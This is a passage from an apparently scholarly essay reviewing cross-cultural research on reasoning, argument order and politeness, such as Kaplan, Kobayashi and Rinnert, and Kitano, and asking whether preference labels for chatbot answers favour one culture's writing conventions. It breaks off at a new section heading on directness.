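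Peng and Nisbett call both patterns mistakes. The Americans shouldn't have become surer of a claim after seeing evidence against it, and the participants in Beijing shouldn't have found an implausible claim more believable after seeing evidence for its more plausible rival. Critics of universalism often cite this experiment, but Peng and Nisbett judge both groups by one standard of evidence, which is the kind of standard universalists defend.

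Researchers disagree about what caused the difference. Mercier suggests that people who care little about a topic give both sides similar ratings, and that the topics may have interested the Americans more. He reports that in preliminary experiments, he and his colleagues got Westerners to respond in the "Chinese" way and Chinese participants to respond in the "Western" way by changing how interesting the topics were. However, the review *Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction* (2010) found that a substantial body of work had replicated the core finding that people differ in how far they see the world as contradictory and changing, and that dialectical thinkers are more often from East Asia. Both could be right, since groups may differ in their general outlook without that outlook determining how their members judge each argument.

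### Eagles and penguins

Norenzayan, Nisbett and colleagues (2002), in *Cultural Preferences for Formal versus Intuitive Reasoning*, studied what happens when a formal rule and an intuition conflict. One of their experiments used arguments such as "All birds have ulnar arteries, therefore all eagles have ulnar arteries", and the same argument about penguins. The two arguments are equally valid because eagles and penguins are all birds, but the one about penguins can feel weaker because penguins are atypical birds.

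Koreans rated arguments about typical cases as more convincing than arguments about unusual ones, while European Americans rated the two about the same. This difference appeared only when each person had seen just one type of argument. When people had seen both types, which made it stand out that cases like penguins were unusual, the Americans showed the effect as strongly as the Koreans.

A change of wording mattered just as much in another experiment. Students saw a drawing, for example of a flower, that shared one defining feature with one group of flowers but looked more like another group overall. When asked which group the flower belonged to, European Americans, Asian Americans and East Asians all mostly went by the single feature. When asked which group it was most similar to, European Americans still went by that feature 69% of the time, but East Asians did so only 41% of the time.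 People in both cultures could use either strategy, and the difference in their preferences showed up only with the second wording.

In the most direct test of logic, Koreans and European Americans judged whether arguments were valid. Some arguments had believable conclusions, some had unbelievable ones, and some were abstract. Norenzayan and colleagues concluded that believability affected the Koreans' judgements more than the European Americans'. Unsworth and Medin, in *Cultural Differences in Belief Bias Associated with Deductive Reasoning?* (2005), reanalysed the data and noticed that the Koreans had been less willing overall to call arguments valid. Accuracy in the table is the average of the percentages of valid arguments accepted and invalid arguments rejected.

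| Arguments | Group | Valid ones accepted | Invalid ones accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Korean | 77.8% | 29.3% | 74.2% |
| Abstract | European American | 85.1% | 39.9% | 72.6% |
| Unbelievable conclusion | Korean | 62.9% | 9.5% | 76.7% |
| Unbelievable conclusion | European American | 76.7% | 16.1% | 80.3% |
| Believable conclusion | Korean | 86.9% | 17.9% | 84.5% |
| Believable conclusion | European American | 92.0% | 27.0% | 82.5% |

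The Koreans rejected more valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but they also accepted fewer invalid ones. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The Americans scored 3.6 points higher on arguments with unbelievable conclusions, so a small gap may still exist there, but the data don't show that either group is worse at logic.

Larger replications leave the question of preference open. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. A finding from Norenzayan and colleagues was one of only three whose size varied significantly with how Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic the participants' societies were. In *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), including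 Norenzayan, dispute that the project shows most psychological effects vary little between cultures, partly because of how it chose its findings and sites.

### Whether order can make an argument better

The psychological evidence therefore fits a modest universalism, on which people everywhere can recognise support and contradiction but differ in which arguments appeal to them. This limits premise 5 for preference labels. Rewarding valid inference, relevant evidence or good calibration rewards better reasoning, even if English-speaking schools teach these things. Whether claims turn out true nine times in ten doesn't depend on the reader's culture, though how readers interpret "probably" might.

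Order is different, because the four-part and conclusion-first answers about taking notes by hand give the same reasons and so, by Siegel's definition, are equally good arguments. A labeller who marks the four-part answer down for its reasoning is mistaken by a standard that holds everywhere. On this point universalism supports the convention argument, which needs a standard of reasoning independent of convention for any label to count as mistaken.

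A universalist who wants to defend conclusion-first order needs to connect it with truth. The philosopher Alvin Goldman provides a way to do this. He treats argumentation as a social practice and judges it by whether it leads people to true beliefs. If so, it matters what readers do with an argument as well as how well its premises support its conclusion, and the case for stating the conclusion early goes like this:

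1. To check an argument, a reader has to ask whether each reason supports the conclusion.
2. A reader who doesn't yet know the conclusion can't ask this, and has to remember the reasons or go back to them later.
3. People forget things and seldom reread, so they will miss more errors when the conclusion comes last.
4. Readers who catch more errors end up with fewer false beliefs.

In the text about copying, readers can test the passage on cars as they read it only if they already know that the writer is defending handwriting. They can then ask whether travel has anything to do with memory. Mathematicians usually state a theorem before they prove it, which helps readers in the same way.

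The argument is plausible for long or complicated answers. It is weak for the answer about bread, where the reader has to keep only one sentence in mind. Even for long answers, its third step is a prediction about readers that experiments on recall and comprehension could prove wrong. MacKenzie would expect the prediction to fail for readers who grew up with arguments that put the conclusion last.

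An early conclusion could also make readers worse judges. Both groups in the table accepted fewer valid arguments when they found the conclusion unbelievable, with acceptance falling by 24 percentage points for Koreans and 15 for European Americans. Readers who learn the conclusion first may judge every reason by whether they like where it leads, whereas reading the evidence first gives them a chance to weigh it before taking sides. The experiment didn't vary order, so it can't show whether this bias outweighs the benefit of knowing what to check for.

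Directness raises a similar issue, since some readers will miss a hint like the one about better places for bread. By Goldman's standard, plain wording is safer when the writer doesn't know who will read the answer, as is usual with a chatbot. Plain wording loses this advantage in accuracy when all the readers understand the hint.

Theorists of rhetoric define a good argument partly by its audience. In *The Secret Lives of Arguments*, the philosopher Christopher Tindale (2024) treats arguments as carriers of hidden assumptions, values and cultural influences, which reveal how the arguer imagined the audience. On a view of this kind, arguing well means arguing well for a particular audience, so an answer that opens with its conclusion may be a poor argument for a reader who takes that as a sign of arrogance. In *Arguing with Arguments*, Siegel (2023) separates an argument's quality from its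 effect on an audience, so he would say that the offended reader has failed to appreciate a good argument.

The dispute is partly about what "good" means, and both sides could share Goldman's aim of true belief while favouring different orders for different readers. If American readers caught more errors when the conclusion came first and Japanese readers caught more when it came last, each group would be better served by a different order. A reward model that scored conclusion-first answers higher for everyone would then lead Japanese readers to more false beliefs, which is a fault by the universalist's own standard.

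## The view that the cultural contrast is overstated

Using different argument orders for American and Japanese readers makes sense only if the two groups have different habits. Some linguists doubt that they do. Others accept that writing differs from place to place but think nationality is the wrong way to sort it. Both groups of linguists dispute premise 1 of the convention argument, that communities differ. Their case is strongest for argument order, because the field's best-known evidence on it came from one collection of student essays.

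### What Kaplan's essays could show

Kaplan wanted to know how people order ideas in their own languages, but he read what they wrote in English. A Korean student's English essay depends partly on what the student learned about writing in Korean, but also on how hard the student finds English and how much practice the student has had in writing arguments. To separate these influences, Kaplan would have needed Korean essays by the same students and English essays by equally inexperienced Americans. Difficulty with English would probably explain the students' indirectness if they came to the point sooner in Korean, and inexperience would probably explain it if the Americans' essays wandered just as much.

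Kaplan also put Chinese and Korean writers under one heading, although the two languages belong to different families and have very different grammars. If their speakers do order ideas the same way, the languages themselves are unlikely to be the reason. Connor also reports the complaint that Kaplan seemed to dismiss differences between closely related languages.

Kaplan's model of English prose was Macaulay, a celebrated historian, so he was comparing foreign students with an ideal that few American students would have met either. Not everyone agrees that English prose moves in a straight line. Mok cites a 1982 account, based on samples by native speakers, that describes English writing as a series of concentric circles around a central theme.

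### Where English writers put the point

*A Discourse-Centered Rhetoric of the Paragraph* (Rodgers, 2011) traces the textbook rule that a paragraph develops a single idea, stated in its topic sentence, to the Scottish logician Alexander Bain, who published it in 1866. Bain expected the topic sentence of an expository paragraph to come first.

Richard Braddock checked this rule in *The Frequency and Placement of Topic Sentences in Expository Prose* (1974), using 25 essays from American magazines such as *Harper's* and *The New Yorker*. He outlined each essay's main points, in the author's own words where possible, and noted where those words came from. The outlines had 761 entries for 889 paragraphs. Braddock could take only 45% of the entries more or less whole from a single sentence. Another 11% began in one sentence and finished in a later one. He pieced together 39% from scattered phrases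 and had to infer 6%.

Clear topic sentences often came late. Of the 190 longer paragraphs that had one, 47% opened with it, 15% had it second, 12% had it last and 26% had it somewhere in between. Braddock pieced together the point of another 355 paragraphs from several phrases or inferred it, and at least 128 more added nothing to an outline. Counting all of these, only about 13% of the paragraphs opened with a complete topic sentence. He had to infer even the main idea or purpose of eight of the 25 essays.

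Braddock made all the outlines himself, and magazine essayists can count on patient readers. His figures for topic sentences also concern paragraphs, so an essay could state its thesis on the first page and still have few topic sentences. Rodgers thought Bain's rule failed to describe many good paragraphs, but he believed that writers usually state a generalisation first and then support it. He thought long passages that build up to their point were fairly uncommon, though he analysed one by the famous stylist Walter Pater, whose essay "Style" (1888) states its purpose only after two paragraphs and 669 words.

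D'Angelo (2015) uses readability research to argue that topic sentences help writers organise their ideas and help readers follow them. Braddock's counts can't refute that, since a skilled writer may leave out a topic sentence that would have helped. But they suggest that English-speaking schools teach conclusion-first order more consistently than English-speaking professionals practise it. A labeller who applied the school rule would mark down many of the essayists Braddock studied.

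### Chinese writing and Chinese schools

In 1985 Bernard Mohan and Winnie Au-Yeung Lo looked for the supposed indirect order in Chinese texts and composition manuals, and found that Chinese organisation did not differ markedly from English. They attributed Chinese students' difficulties to schooling, since English lessons in Hong Kong concentrated on correct sentences and gave students little practice in organising a whole text. On this account, a student's essay may wander because the student has not yet learned how to organise a long argument, rather than because the student is following a Chinese pattern.

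In 1993, Mok described similar lessons in Japan. High-school students mostly combined, paraphrased and translated sentences in their English classes, and they had little training in writing Japanese after elementary school.

A teacher who gives an essay a low grade may be penalising a convention if the student has learned to order arguments differently. But if the student hasn't learned any way to order them, the essay may really be badly organised, and readers in the student's own country might agree.

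In *A Review of Contemporary Chinese University Writing (Course) Books*, Kirkpatrick and Xu (2012) found mixed advice about order. One textbook author, Wu Hanxiang, wants a clear, explicit thesis but allows the argument to come either at the beginning or in a summary at the end. Another, Qiao, recommends developing the central theme linearly and logically, and also mentions the four-part pattern as a possible structure. Since 2000, candidates for the Chinese civil service have had to write an argumentative essay of about 1,200 words, and in a guide for them, Ye advises opening briskly and making themes explicit.

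Some of this advice has foreign roots. *The End of Empire and External Influences*, another chapter of the same book, describes a school for interpreters that opened in 1862, where many teachers were missionaries who brought Western methods of learning. After 1919, a large number of translations from European languages changed Chinese prose style.

Conclusion-first order also has roots in China. Kirkpatrick and Xu maintain that deductive reasoning has always existed there alongside inductive reasoning, and the philosopher Wang Chong favoured it in the first century. Classical writers did often put reasons before claims, partly because an official who opened with unwelcome advice to an emperor took a serious risk. Writers addressing an equal don't have this reason to delay their claims.

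*Rhetorical education through writing instruction across cultures* (Liu, 2019) compared online materials that teach argumentative writing to American and mainland Chinese school students. Both sets described the same purpose for an argument, taught the same three-part structure and gave formal logic the same role, though they differed in other ways. According to Kirkpatrick and Xu, most Chinese university students get little instruction in writing Chinese, and many get more in writing English.

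### From languages to situations

The applied linguist Ryuko Kubota objected to dividing writing into Eastern and Western types because she thought it promoted the idea that Western writing is superior. She also criticised Hinds for generalising about Japanese from a narrow range of texts, mainly a single newspaper column. A label such as "reader-responsible" poorly describes a Japanese engineer who writes terse reports, and it suggests that a language's conventions stay the same across generations.

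By 1987, Mok reports, Kaplan himself had retreated to the view that writers can use every kind of organisation in any written language, although each language has its preferences. He also admitted that methods for analysing texts had been underdeveloped in 1966. His revised claim is about frequency, so it is easier to test and harder to refute with a few counterexamples. It also gives weaker support to the convention argument. If 70% of essays in one language and 50% in another put the conclusion first, readers of both languages would regularly meet both orders, and neither would seem foreign to them.

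Some differences do appear in comparisons that avoid Kaplan's main mistake. Mok describes 1984 research by Hiroe Kobayashi, who found that Japanese people writing in Japanese tended to move from the specific to the general, while Americans tended to do the reverse. According to Connor, Finnish writers delay their topic in grant proposals and letters as well as in academic articles. The Finnish case also fits badly with a division between East and West.

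Connor responded to the critics by continuing to compare writing but no longer treating the national language as the main explanation for differences. She later renamed the field intercultural rhetoric. In her view, differences in writing can come from a first language or national culture, but also from schooling, an academic discipline, the genre, or a mismatch between what the writer and reader expect.

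She uses two studies of Chinese business letters to show how much the situation matters. In one, all 20 sales letters from mainland China had a linear structure. In the other, a study of request letters from companies in Hong Kong, Chinese writers delayed the request and justified it throughout the letter, while native English writers made it more directly. Kong, who carried out the second study, attributed the difference to how the parties saw their relationship. The native English writers treated the exchange as one between busy people who wanted information, while the Chinese writers showed more deference. If Kong is right, the same Chinese manager could put the point early in a sales letter and late in a request.

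Conventions can also converge within a few years. Connor and a colleague studied job applications by Finnish, Flemish and American writers over ten years. The groups differed more in the early letters than in the later ones, and Connor speculated that a universal form of the application letter might be emerging.

### A rubric for Chinese essays

A more recent example is *ESSAYBENCH* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well language models write Chinese essays. Researchers in Tokyo and at the Chinese company Huawei released it in June 2025. It contains 728 prompts in four genres, and an automated judge gives each essay a mark from 1 to 10 on every question in a list. One question for argumentative essays is whether the essay states its thesis explicitly at the very beginning.

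For narrative essays, by contrast, one question in the Chinese rubric is whether the story has qi-cheng-zhuan-he, the traditional four-part pattern. The English translation mentions only a clear beginning, middle and end, so someone reading it wouldn't know the pattern was there.

The questions fall under six headings, which Gao and colleagues rank from basic to advanced. Each step up the ranking multiplies the weight by three. For argumentative essays, the weights are:

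| Heading | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Argument (includes the position of the thesis) | 1 | 1.3% |
| Evidence | 3 | 3.9% |
| Argumentation methods | 9 | 11.8% |
| Logical development | 9 | 11.8% |
| Expression | 27 | 35.5% |
| Endings | 27 | 35.5% |

The rubric favours an early thesis, but the position of the thesis is only one of five questions under "Argument". The judge is told to average the questions under each heading, so raising an essay's score on this question from 1 to 10 would add only about 0.02 points out of 10 overall. The same improvement on one of the four questions about the ending would add about 0.8. Those questions include whether the ending answers the introduction, draws the arguments together and offers the reader some insight.

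To check the scores, 14 professional annotators with backgrounds in Chinese linguistics compared essays in pairs. The strongest automated judge ranked the argumentative essays much as they did, with a correlation of 0.795. That correlation covers the whole rubric, so it can't show whether the annotators cared where the thesis appeared. Even though they specialised in the same language, the annotators often disagreed about which essay was better. Their agreement on argumentative essays was 0.477, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

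One of at least three possible explanations for the question about an early thesis in a Chinese rubric is that Chinese argument never differed from English in this respect. The older Chinese examples show that writers could put the conclusion first, but a rubric from 2025 can't show how common this used to be. The Japanese and Finnish comparisons are also evidence against the broader idea that all such contrasts were imaginary.

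Chinese writers may once have put their conclusions later and gradually stopped. The translations after 1919 and the convergence of job applications make this plausible. But the four-part pattern still appears in the questions about stories, which suggests that the older conventions have not faded everywhere.

The spread of a school genre would explain both parts of the rubric. Teachers and examiners in many countries now expect an argumentative essay to have an explicit thesis, whatever they expect of a story. Gao and colleagues based their headings on rubrics for scoring English essays and adapted them to Chinese conventions, so the question about the thesis may have come from English-language testing. It would have been easy to accept, because Chinese textbooks already told students to state the thesis explicitly, even when they let students choose where to put it.

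A genre can spread even with some change over time and some remaining national preferences. But genre, schooling and period all affect where the conclusion goes, and writers in the same country vary widely.

### Whose conventions the labels would favour

The convention argument can survive this criticism if "community" in premise 1 no longer means a nation. People who have learned to write examination essays or grant proposals share habits that many of their compatriots lack. Connor's example is the European Union, where scientists from all member countries rated research proposals written in English. She suggests their mixed backgrounds changed the standard and may have produced a new "Eurorhetoric". Labellers recruited from ten countries might likewise settle on a convention that isn't the norm in any of those countries.

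On this version of the view, the labels may neglect the preferences of people in the labellers' own country. A graduate in Beijing who prepared for the civil service examination may like the same answers as a graduate in Chicago, while someone in either city who left school at fifteen may prefer different ones. If Chinese and American graduates chose the same answers in a study, that would count against a national bias in the labels but not against a bias towards the educated. To detect a bias towards the educated, researchers would have to compare people in the same country with different schooling or jobs.

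This version also makes it harder to dismiss conclusion-first order as merely a convention. An examiner with a hundred essays to mark and a labeller with a long queue of answers both have a practical reason to want the main point first. Their preference may come more from their work than from their culture. Someone who has asked a chatbot one question and has time to think about the answer may not share it.

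## How readers from different communities grade and recall the same text

Readers may judge writing by the conventions they learned, whether or not they have a practical reason to want the main point first (premise 2 of the convention argument). Ordinary marks are poor evidence for this, because essays that differ in form usually differ in content too. In *The Transfer of L1 Rhetoric in L2 Texts*, native readers gave higher marks to compositions whose paragraphs opened with topic sentences than to those that left the topic implicit. But the students who used topic sentences may also have had more to say.

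A better test is to reorder the same content, or to give the same text to readers from different communities. These experiments are the closest human parallel to preference labelling, and researchers have run most of them with Japanese readers.

### Sixteen versions of two essays

Hiroe Kobayashi and Carol Rinnert ran an experiment in Japan and published the main results in 1996. Kobayashi describes the design in *The Relative Influence of Language Use Errors and Coherence Breaks*. They started with two student essays, one on how television affects family life and one comparing cars with bicycles, and prepared each in an American and a Japanese pattern. They then made four versions of each of these texts, sixteen in all: one without faults, one with 25 typical grammar and vocabulary mistakes, one with sentences out of order inside the body paragraphs, and one with both kinds of fault.

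There were 465 readers in four groups:

- 127 Japanese university students who had received no specific instruction in English writing at university
- 128 Japanese students who had received at least a semester of it
- 104 Japanese teachers of English
- 106 teachers who were native speakers of English, most of them from the United States and Canada

Each person read one essay on each topic and marked it out of 10 for content, clarity and five other qualities. The table gives the average marks for two of these qualities.

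| Version | Content | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 7.13 | 8.06 |
| Sentences out of order | 6.73 | 7.37 |
| Language mistakes | 6.43 | 6.89 |
| Both faults | 6.20 | 6.42 |

Kobayashi and Rinnert kept the content of each essay the same, but language mistakes still lowered the mark for content by 0.7 points. Japanese teachers took off 1.5 points and native English teachers 0.9, while neither group of students took off as much as half a point. Kobayashi thinks the teachers noticed more of the mistakes and may also have used their marks to reward or punish. Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect among crowdworkers, whose marks for one quality were affected by faults of another kind.

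Misplaced sentences significantly lowered the marks for clarity but not for content, so readers kept the two qualities partly separate. But a misplaced sentence would be a fault in any tradition. The misplaced sentences mixed up the past and the present in the television essay, and the advantages and disadvantages of each vehicle in the other essay.

The comparison between the American and Japanese patterns is a more direct test of premise 2. In the first analysis of the data, the pattern made no significant difference to the marks overall, so Kobayashi left it out of her later analysis. But opposite preferences can cancel out in an average, and Rinnert reports that on the television essay, the students without training tended to prefer the Japanese pattern, the native English teachers tended to prefer the American one, and the other two groups fell in between.

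For the essay on cars and bicycles, however, the native English teachers gave the Japanese version higher marks than the American one. Kobayashi suggests they may have been responding to the Japanese version's linking expressions and vivid vocabulary. If so, the two versions differed in more than their arrangement. There were only two topics, so it is hard to know which result is typical.

Readers also explained their marks. Some untrained students found the American version of the television essay redundant because it stated its main point in the introduction and repeated it in the conclusion. They also thought it one-sided. Native English teachers, along with many of the Japanese teachers and trained students, complained that the Japanese version had no thesis at the start and took no stand at the end.

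The complaint about a missing stand concerns the essay's content rather than its order. Wang (2010), in *Cultural Experience as Rater-Text Interaction*, notes that Rinnert and Kobayashi list a thesis arguing for a particular position as an English feature and the absence of any strong position as a Japanese one. The Japanese version of the essay on vehicles ends by saying that the choice depends on a person's lifestyle and needs, and it makes no recommendation anywhere. Expecting a recommendation may itself be a convention, but including one still changes what an essay says. The experiment is therefore good evidence that readers responded differently to two overall styles of essay, but much weaker evidence about where they wanted the conclusion.

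### How training changes a reader's standards

*Differing Perceptions of EFL Writing among Readers in Japan* (Rinnert and Kobayashi, 2001) found that Japanese readers differed in how they judged English essays, so nationality alone did not determine their judgments. Students without training focused mostly on content. The trained students and the Japanese teachers cared more about clarity, logical connections and organisation, and their perceptions tended to be closer to those of the native English teachers. Rinnert and Kobayashi concluded that Japanese readers of English gradually move from the features they prefer in Japanese writing towards those of English writing.

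Wang describes the 2001 paper as a follow-up that tested whether the earlier findings would hold. But it reports the same number of readers in the same four groups, so it probably analyses the same responses and adds little independent support. It also compares different people instead of following the same people over time, and students who already liked English-style essays may have been more likely to take writing courses or become English teachers. Teaching is still a plausible cause of the preference, since English writing courses teach students to look for an early thesis and a clear line of support.

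People can also learn a second standard without giving up their first. In *Rhetorical Perception of Korean University Students*, Walker (2010) asked 303 students at a South Korean university which style they considered ideal in Korean and which in English. Asking about each language makes sense because someone may want an early thesis in an English essay but not in a Korean one. That person's preference labels on English answers would be a poor guide to what they want to read in Korean.

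Experience affects different groups of readers differently. In *Local and ENS Rating of EFL Composition in Arabic 'Culturo-Linguistic' context* (1999), 106 instructors, some native English speakers and some native Arabic speakers, marked the language, content and rhetorical structure of two English compositions by Arabic speakers. The instructors' cultural and linguistic background influenced the marks more than anything else. Experienced instructors were more rigid than less experienced ones, and formal training had no consistent effect.

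In *Native and Non-native Reactions to ESL Compositions*, 274 native speakers of English or Japanese rated two compositions by Japanese students. The English speakers were stricter about grammar and naturalness, but those of higher academic rank were more generous. Readers from the two communities gave the same texts different marks, but the study did not vary the order of the argument, so the disagreement may have been mostly about language.

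Wang's own experiment bears on whether living in another culture changes a reader's standards. It compared 27 teachers of English in three groups: Americans who had never been to China, Americans who had taught there for more than a year, and native speakers of Chinese. After some training in marking, they scored essays from 1 to 5. The two American groups gave similar scores, and the Chinese teachers' scores differed significantly from both. Teaching in China apparently did little to change the Americans' scores, though a modest effect would have been easy to miss with so few teachers. Wang also cites Liz Hamp-Lyons's earlier finding that markers with experience of another language community became more tolerant of its patterns in students' English.

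The kind of training markers receive also matters. Wang describes research by Jeff Johnson and Gad Lim on 17 markers for an English test at the University of Michigan, most of whom had trained and qualified for the job. Johnson and Lim found no bias related to the markers' first languages, but only four markers were not native English speakers. Elana Shohamy and colleagues compared teachers with people in other occupations and found significant differences only between people with and without training in marking.

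Training labellers might therefore reduce the differences between them. But if the instructions favour one convention, the labellers may agree only because they have all learned it, as premise 3 implies.

Readers can also give a text the same score for different reasons. Wang describes an experiment in which Ling Shi asked 23 native and 23 non-native English-speaking teachers to judge ten essays by Chinese college students. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, but the native speakers made more positive comments about content and language, while the non-native speakers made more negative comments about organisation and length. A preference label would record the teachers' agreement but not their different reasons.

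### Japanese essays in two countries

Most of these experiments used English essays written by learners, or imitations of such essays, so readers may have confused an unfamiliar pattern with a lack of skill. Kitano's *Cross-cultural differences in written discourse patterns* (1990) avoided this problem by using Japanese texts from newspapers and a book of essays. Japanese readers read the originals and American readers read sentence-by-sentence translations, which kept the order of ideas.

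Kitano was testing John Hinds's 1982 result. Hinds asked Japanese and English readers to rate short articles from *Tensei Jingo*, a Japanese newspaper column, for unity, focus and coherence on five-point scales. The Japanese readers consistently rated them 1.3 to 2.2 points higher than the English readers, and Hinds thought the four-part pattern might be part of the reason.

Kitano added an overall rating to Hinds's three, so a text could score between 4 and 20. Twenty university instructors in each country rated three of the texts, with these average results:

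| Text | Japanese instructors | American instructors |
|---|---|---|
| A column on whether horses weep | 15.55 | 14.20 |
| An essay in the four-part pattern | 12.85 | 14.45 |
| An article from *Tensei Jingo* | 12.00 | 10.08 |

Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly, but they ranked the texts differently, and the Americans gave the four-part essay their highest average score. Kitano thought its ideas developed in a fairly straight line, with good transitions and a stated thesis. Kitano also thought Japanese readers may have found it long-winded. The result contradicts the simple prediction that American readers will mark down the four-part pattern.

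Forty American students and forty Japanese graduates agreed even more closely. On the five texts that all of them read, the two groups' average total scores never differed by more than 0.8 points out of 20.

The instructions may partly explain the similar scores. Kitano told the Americans to treat the texts as work for a first-year writing class, the Japanese instructors to imagine that university students had written them, and the Japanese graduates to imagine that ordinary people had. The Americans may have graded generously because they expected little of first-year students. Kitano also avoided topics that depended heavily on Japanese culture, which would have removed one possible reason for low American marks.

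Translation caused another difficulty. In an article about migrating birds, the word "I" appears five times in the English version and never in the Japanese, because Japanese sentences often omit it. Some Americans thought the use of "I" made the English too informal for academic writing, but the Japanese readers never saw it.

American readers usually gave higher scores to texts that seemed more like English compositions. Among the students, the correlation between total score and perceived likeness ranged from 0.44 to 0.90, depending on the text. But the same people gave both ratings, so someone who disliked a text may have been more willing to say it was unlike an English composition. The instructors' ratings of the four-part essay showed no significant correlation, and some instructors gave it high marks even though they saw it as different from an English essay.

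Kitano also tried to make one text more like English writing by changing its order. The article was about the US Navy shooting down an Iranian airliner. The original opened with an anecdote about a New York policeman and the idea of shooting before being shot, and the revised version opened with the airliner. About twenty American students read each version. The revised version scored 11.1 out of 20 on average and the original 13.6, a difference that could have been due to chance, but the revised version scored significantly lower for coherence.

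The revised version was a poor imitation of conclusion-first order because Kitano had moved the topic forward but left the conclusion at the end. The American students thought it was less like English writing than the original. Kitano suspected that the anecdote had softened the criticism of the United States, and that the article seemed too blunt without it. In a small pilot with a different article, nine people gave the rearranged version considerably higher marks than ten others gave the original. Kitano had also added linking words to that version, so the new order may not explain the higher marks.

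### What readers remember

Grades measure what readers approve of, which may not be what helps them understand. A reader could prefer conclusion-first order without learning more from it, or learn more from it despite disliking it. This matters for premise 5 because if stating the conclusion early helped readers understand an argument, doing so would be more than a convention.

*Japanese readers' comprehension of and preferences for inductively versus deductively organized text* (Fukuoka and Spyridakis, 2000) tested Japanese readers on expository texts that put the conclusion either first or last. The readers recalled more from the conclusion-last texts, although their preferences were less clear. *The effect of inductively versus deductively organized text* (Spyridakis and Fukuoka, 2002) compared Japanese and American readers. The Japanese readers again recalled more from conclusion-last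 text, while the Americans performed equally well with either order.

Neither group did better with conclusion-first text, which is evidence against the idea that an early conclusion makes every argument easier to take in. The Americans' results also don't fit the idea that people do best with the order their schools teach. Perhaps they were so used to both orders that neither gave them trouble, which would be unsurprising if they had read many essays like those Braddock studied.

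The American results also make it less likely that the conclusion-last texts were simply more memorable, because the Americans should then have remembered them better too. The Japanese results fit well with MacKenzie's view that indirect order causes no difficulty for readers who are used to it. But one comparison between two groups is not enough to show that familiarity was the cause.

Chu, Swaffar and Charney (2002), in *Cultural Representations of Rhetorical Conventions*, ran a larger experiment with 120 first-year and 120 final-year university students in Taiwan. They took four English passages that followed Chinese conventions and rewrote each to follow English conventions. Every student read two of the passages, one in each style, and took a recall test immediately and another a week later.

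According to Jordan's *Rhetoric's Outliers in Second Language Writing*, the original passages were editorials from a bilingual Taiwanese magazine. The new versions stated the thesis explicitly, gave background earlier, argued deductively and used more linking words. The students consistently recalled more from the originals, even though these changes are supposed to help readers.

The difference was about as large for final-year students as for first-year ones. This seems to conflict with Rinnert and Kobayashi's finding that training changes what readers value. But Jordan notes that, at least before the late 1990s, English teaching in Taiwan gave little attention to the structure of whole texts, so the older students may have known more English without having learned much about how English writers organise an argument.

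The students generally didn't notice that the two styles differed. If form can affect understanding without readers noticing, asking labellers to explain their choices won't always reveal its influence. Interest in a topic and familiarity with it also changed the size of the effect, which was stronger for two of the four topics.

Chu and colleagues tested only Taiwanese students, so they can't rule out that the original editorials were easier for anyone to remember, including native English speakers. The new versions changed the thesis, background and linking words along with the order, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

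Other work with Chinese speakers also suggests that organisation affects comprehension. In *Chinese L1 Schoolchildren Reading in English*, Sharp (2002) gave 490 Hong Kong pupils, with an average age of 14, four English texts with the same subject matter but different organisation. The pupils took a recall test and a cloze test, in which readers fill in missing words, and comprehension clearly differed between the texts. *Intercultural rhetoric and reading comprehension in a second language* (Sharp, 2010) concluded that Chinese patterns of organisation clearly affected Chinese-speaking students' comprehension. On Korean, Rinnert cites William Eggington's 1987 work as part of the evidence that a text's pattern affects how well readers understand it.

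The students in Taiwan and Hong Kong were reading in a second language. Readers who struggle with vocabulary and grammar have less attention left to follow an unfamiliar order, so the effect may be smaller when people read in their own language. Results from students who read English editorials for a test may not fully apply to a person in Taipei who asks a chatbot a question in Chinese.

Recall is also only part of understanding. The universalist case for early conclusions depends on readers catching more errors, but the recall experiments didn't test whether they do. Someone can remember every detail of an argument without noticing a flaw in it. Higher recall scores also don't mean that readers found what they needed sooner, which may matter most to someone with a practical question.

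Taken together, the experiments don't support the idea that putting the conclusion first helps everyone remember more. Familiar patterns seem to help some readers, though the evidence comes mainly from East Asia. American readers may prefer an early conclusion mostly for taste or convenience, unless it helps them in ways that recall tests miss.

### Choosing between two versions

Small preferences were hard to detect in Kobayashi and Rinnert's experiment because each reader saw only one version of each essay. Marks for the same version usually had a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 to 2 points, partly because some people mark more strictly than others. Labellers usually compare two answers side by side, so strictness matters much less because it affects both. A preference too weak to show up in average marks could therefore still decide many choices between otherwise equally good answers.

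Seeing both versions may also change what readers pay attention to, as it did for the Americans in the experiment on eagles and penguins. Labellers might care more about where the conclusion comes when they can see an alternative.

In *Effects of Modification of Style on EFL Learners' reading comprehension*, Nagasaka asked 58 Japanese college students in two classes which of two versions of an English business letter they preferred, after they had seen both. The letter cancelled an order for electric fans. One version first explained that the fans were late, that nobody had given a reason and that the best time to sell them had passed, and then cancelled the order. The other version began with the cancellation.

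Each class read one version and took a ten-question test, then read the other version a week later and took another test. In interviews afterwards, 48 of the 58 students preferred the conclusion-last letter. If those choices were used as preference labels, that letter's Bradley–Terry score would be about 1.6 higher. A reward model trained only on these students' preferences would favour putting the conclusion last, whereas under the convention argument current labels should favour putting it first.

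The tests are weak evidence that one order was easier to understand. The class that began with the conclusion-first letter scored better, which Nagasaka thought might conflict with the preference. But that class also scored better a week later, after reading the conclusion-last letter. It may have been the stronger class, since Nagasaka used existing classes instead of assigning students at random, or reading the conclusion-first letter may have helped the students with the second test.

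Most of the students said the conclusion-last letter was more polite. Its reasons prepared the supplier for bad news, much as the anecdote about the policeman prepared American readers for criticism of their navy. In both cases, putting the main point earlier also made the text seem blunter. Readers who dislike an early conclusion may be objecting to its directness, and might accept the same order if the wording were gentler or the news were good.

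## Whether norms of directness and politeness differ between communities

Communities that agree on how to order an argument could still disagree about how openly to say something unwelcome. The evidence on premise 1 for directness comes mainly from conversation, especially requests, because researchers can ask people in many countries what they would say in the same situation.

### How listeners get from words to meaning

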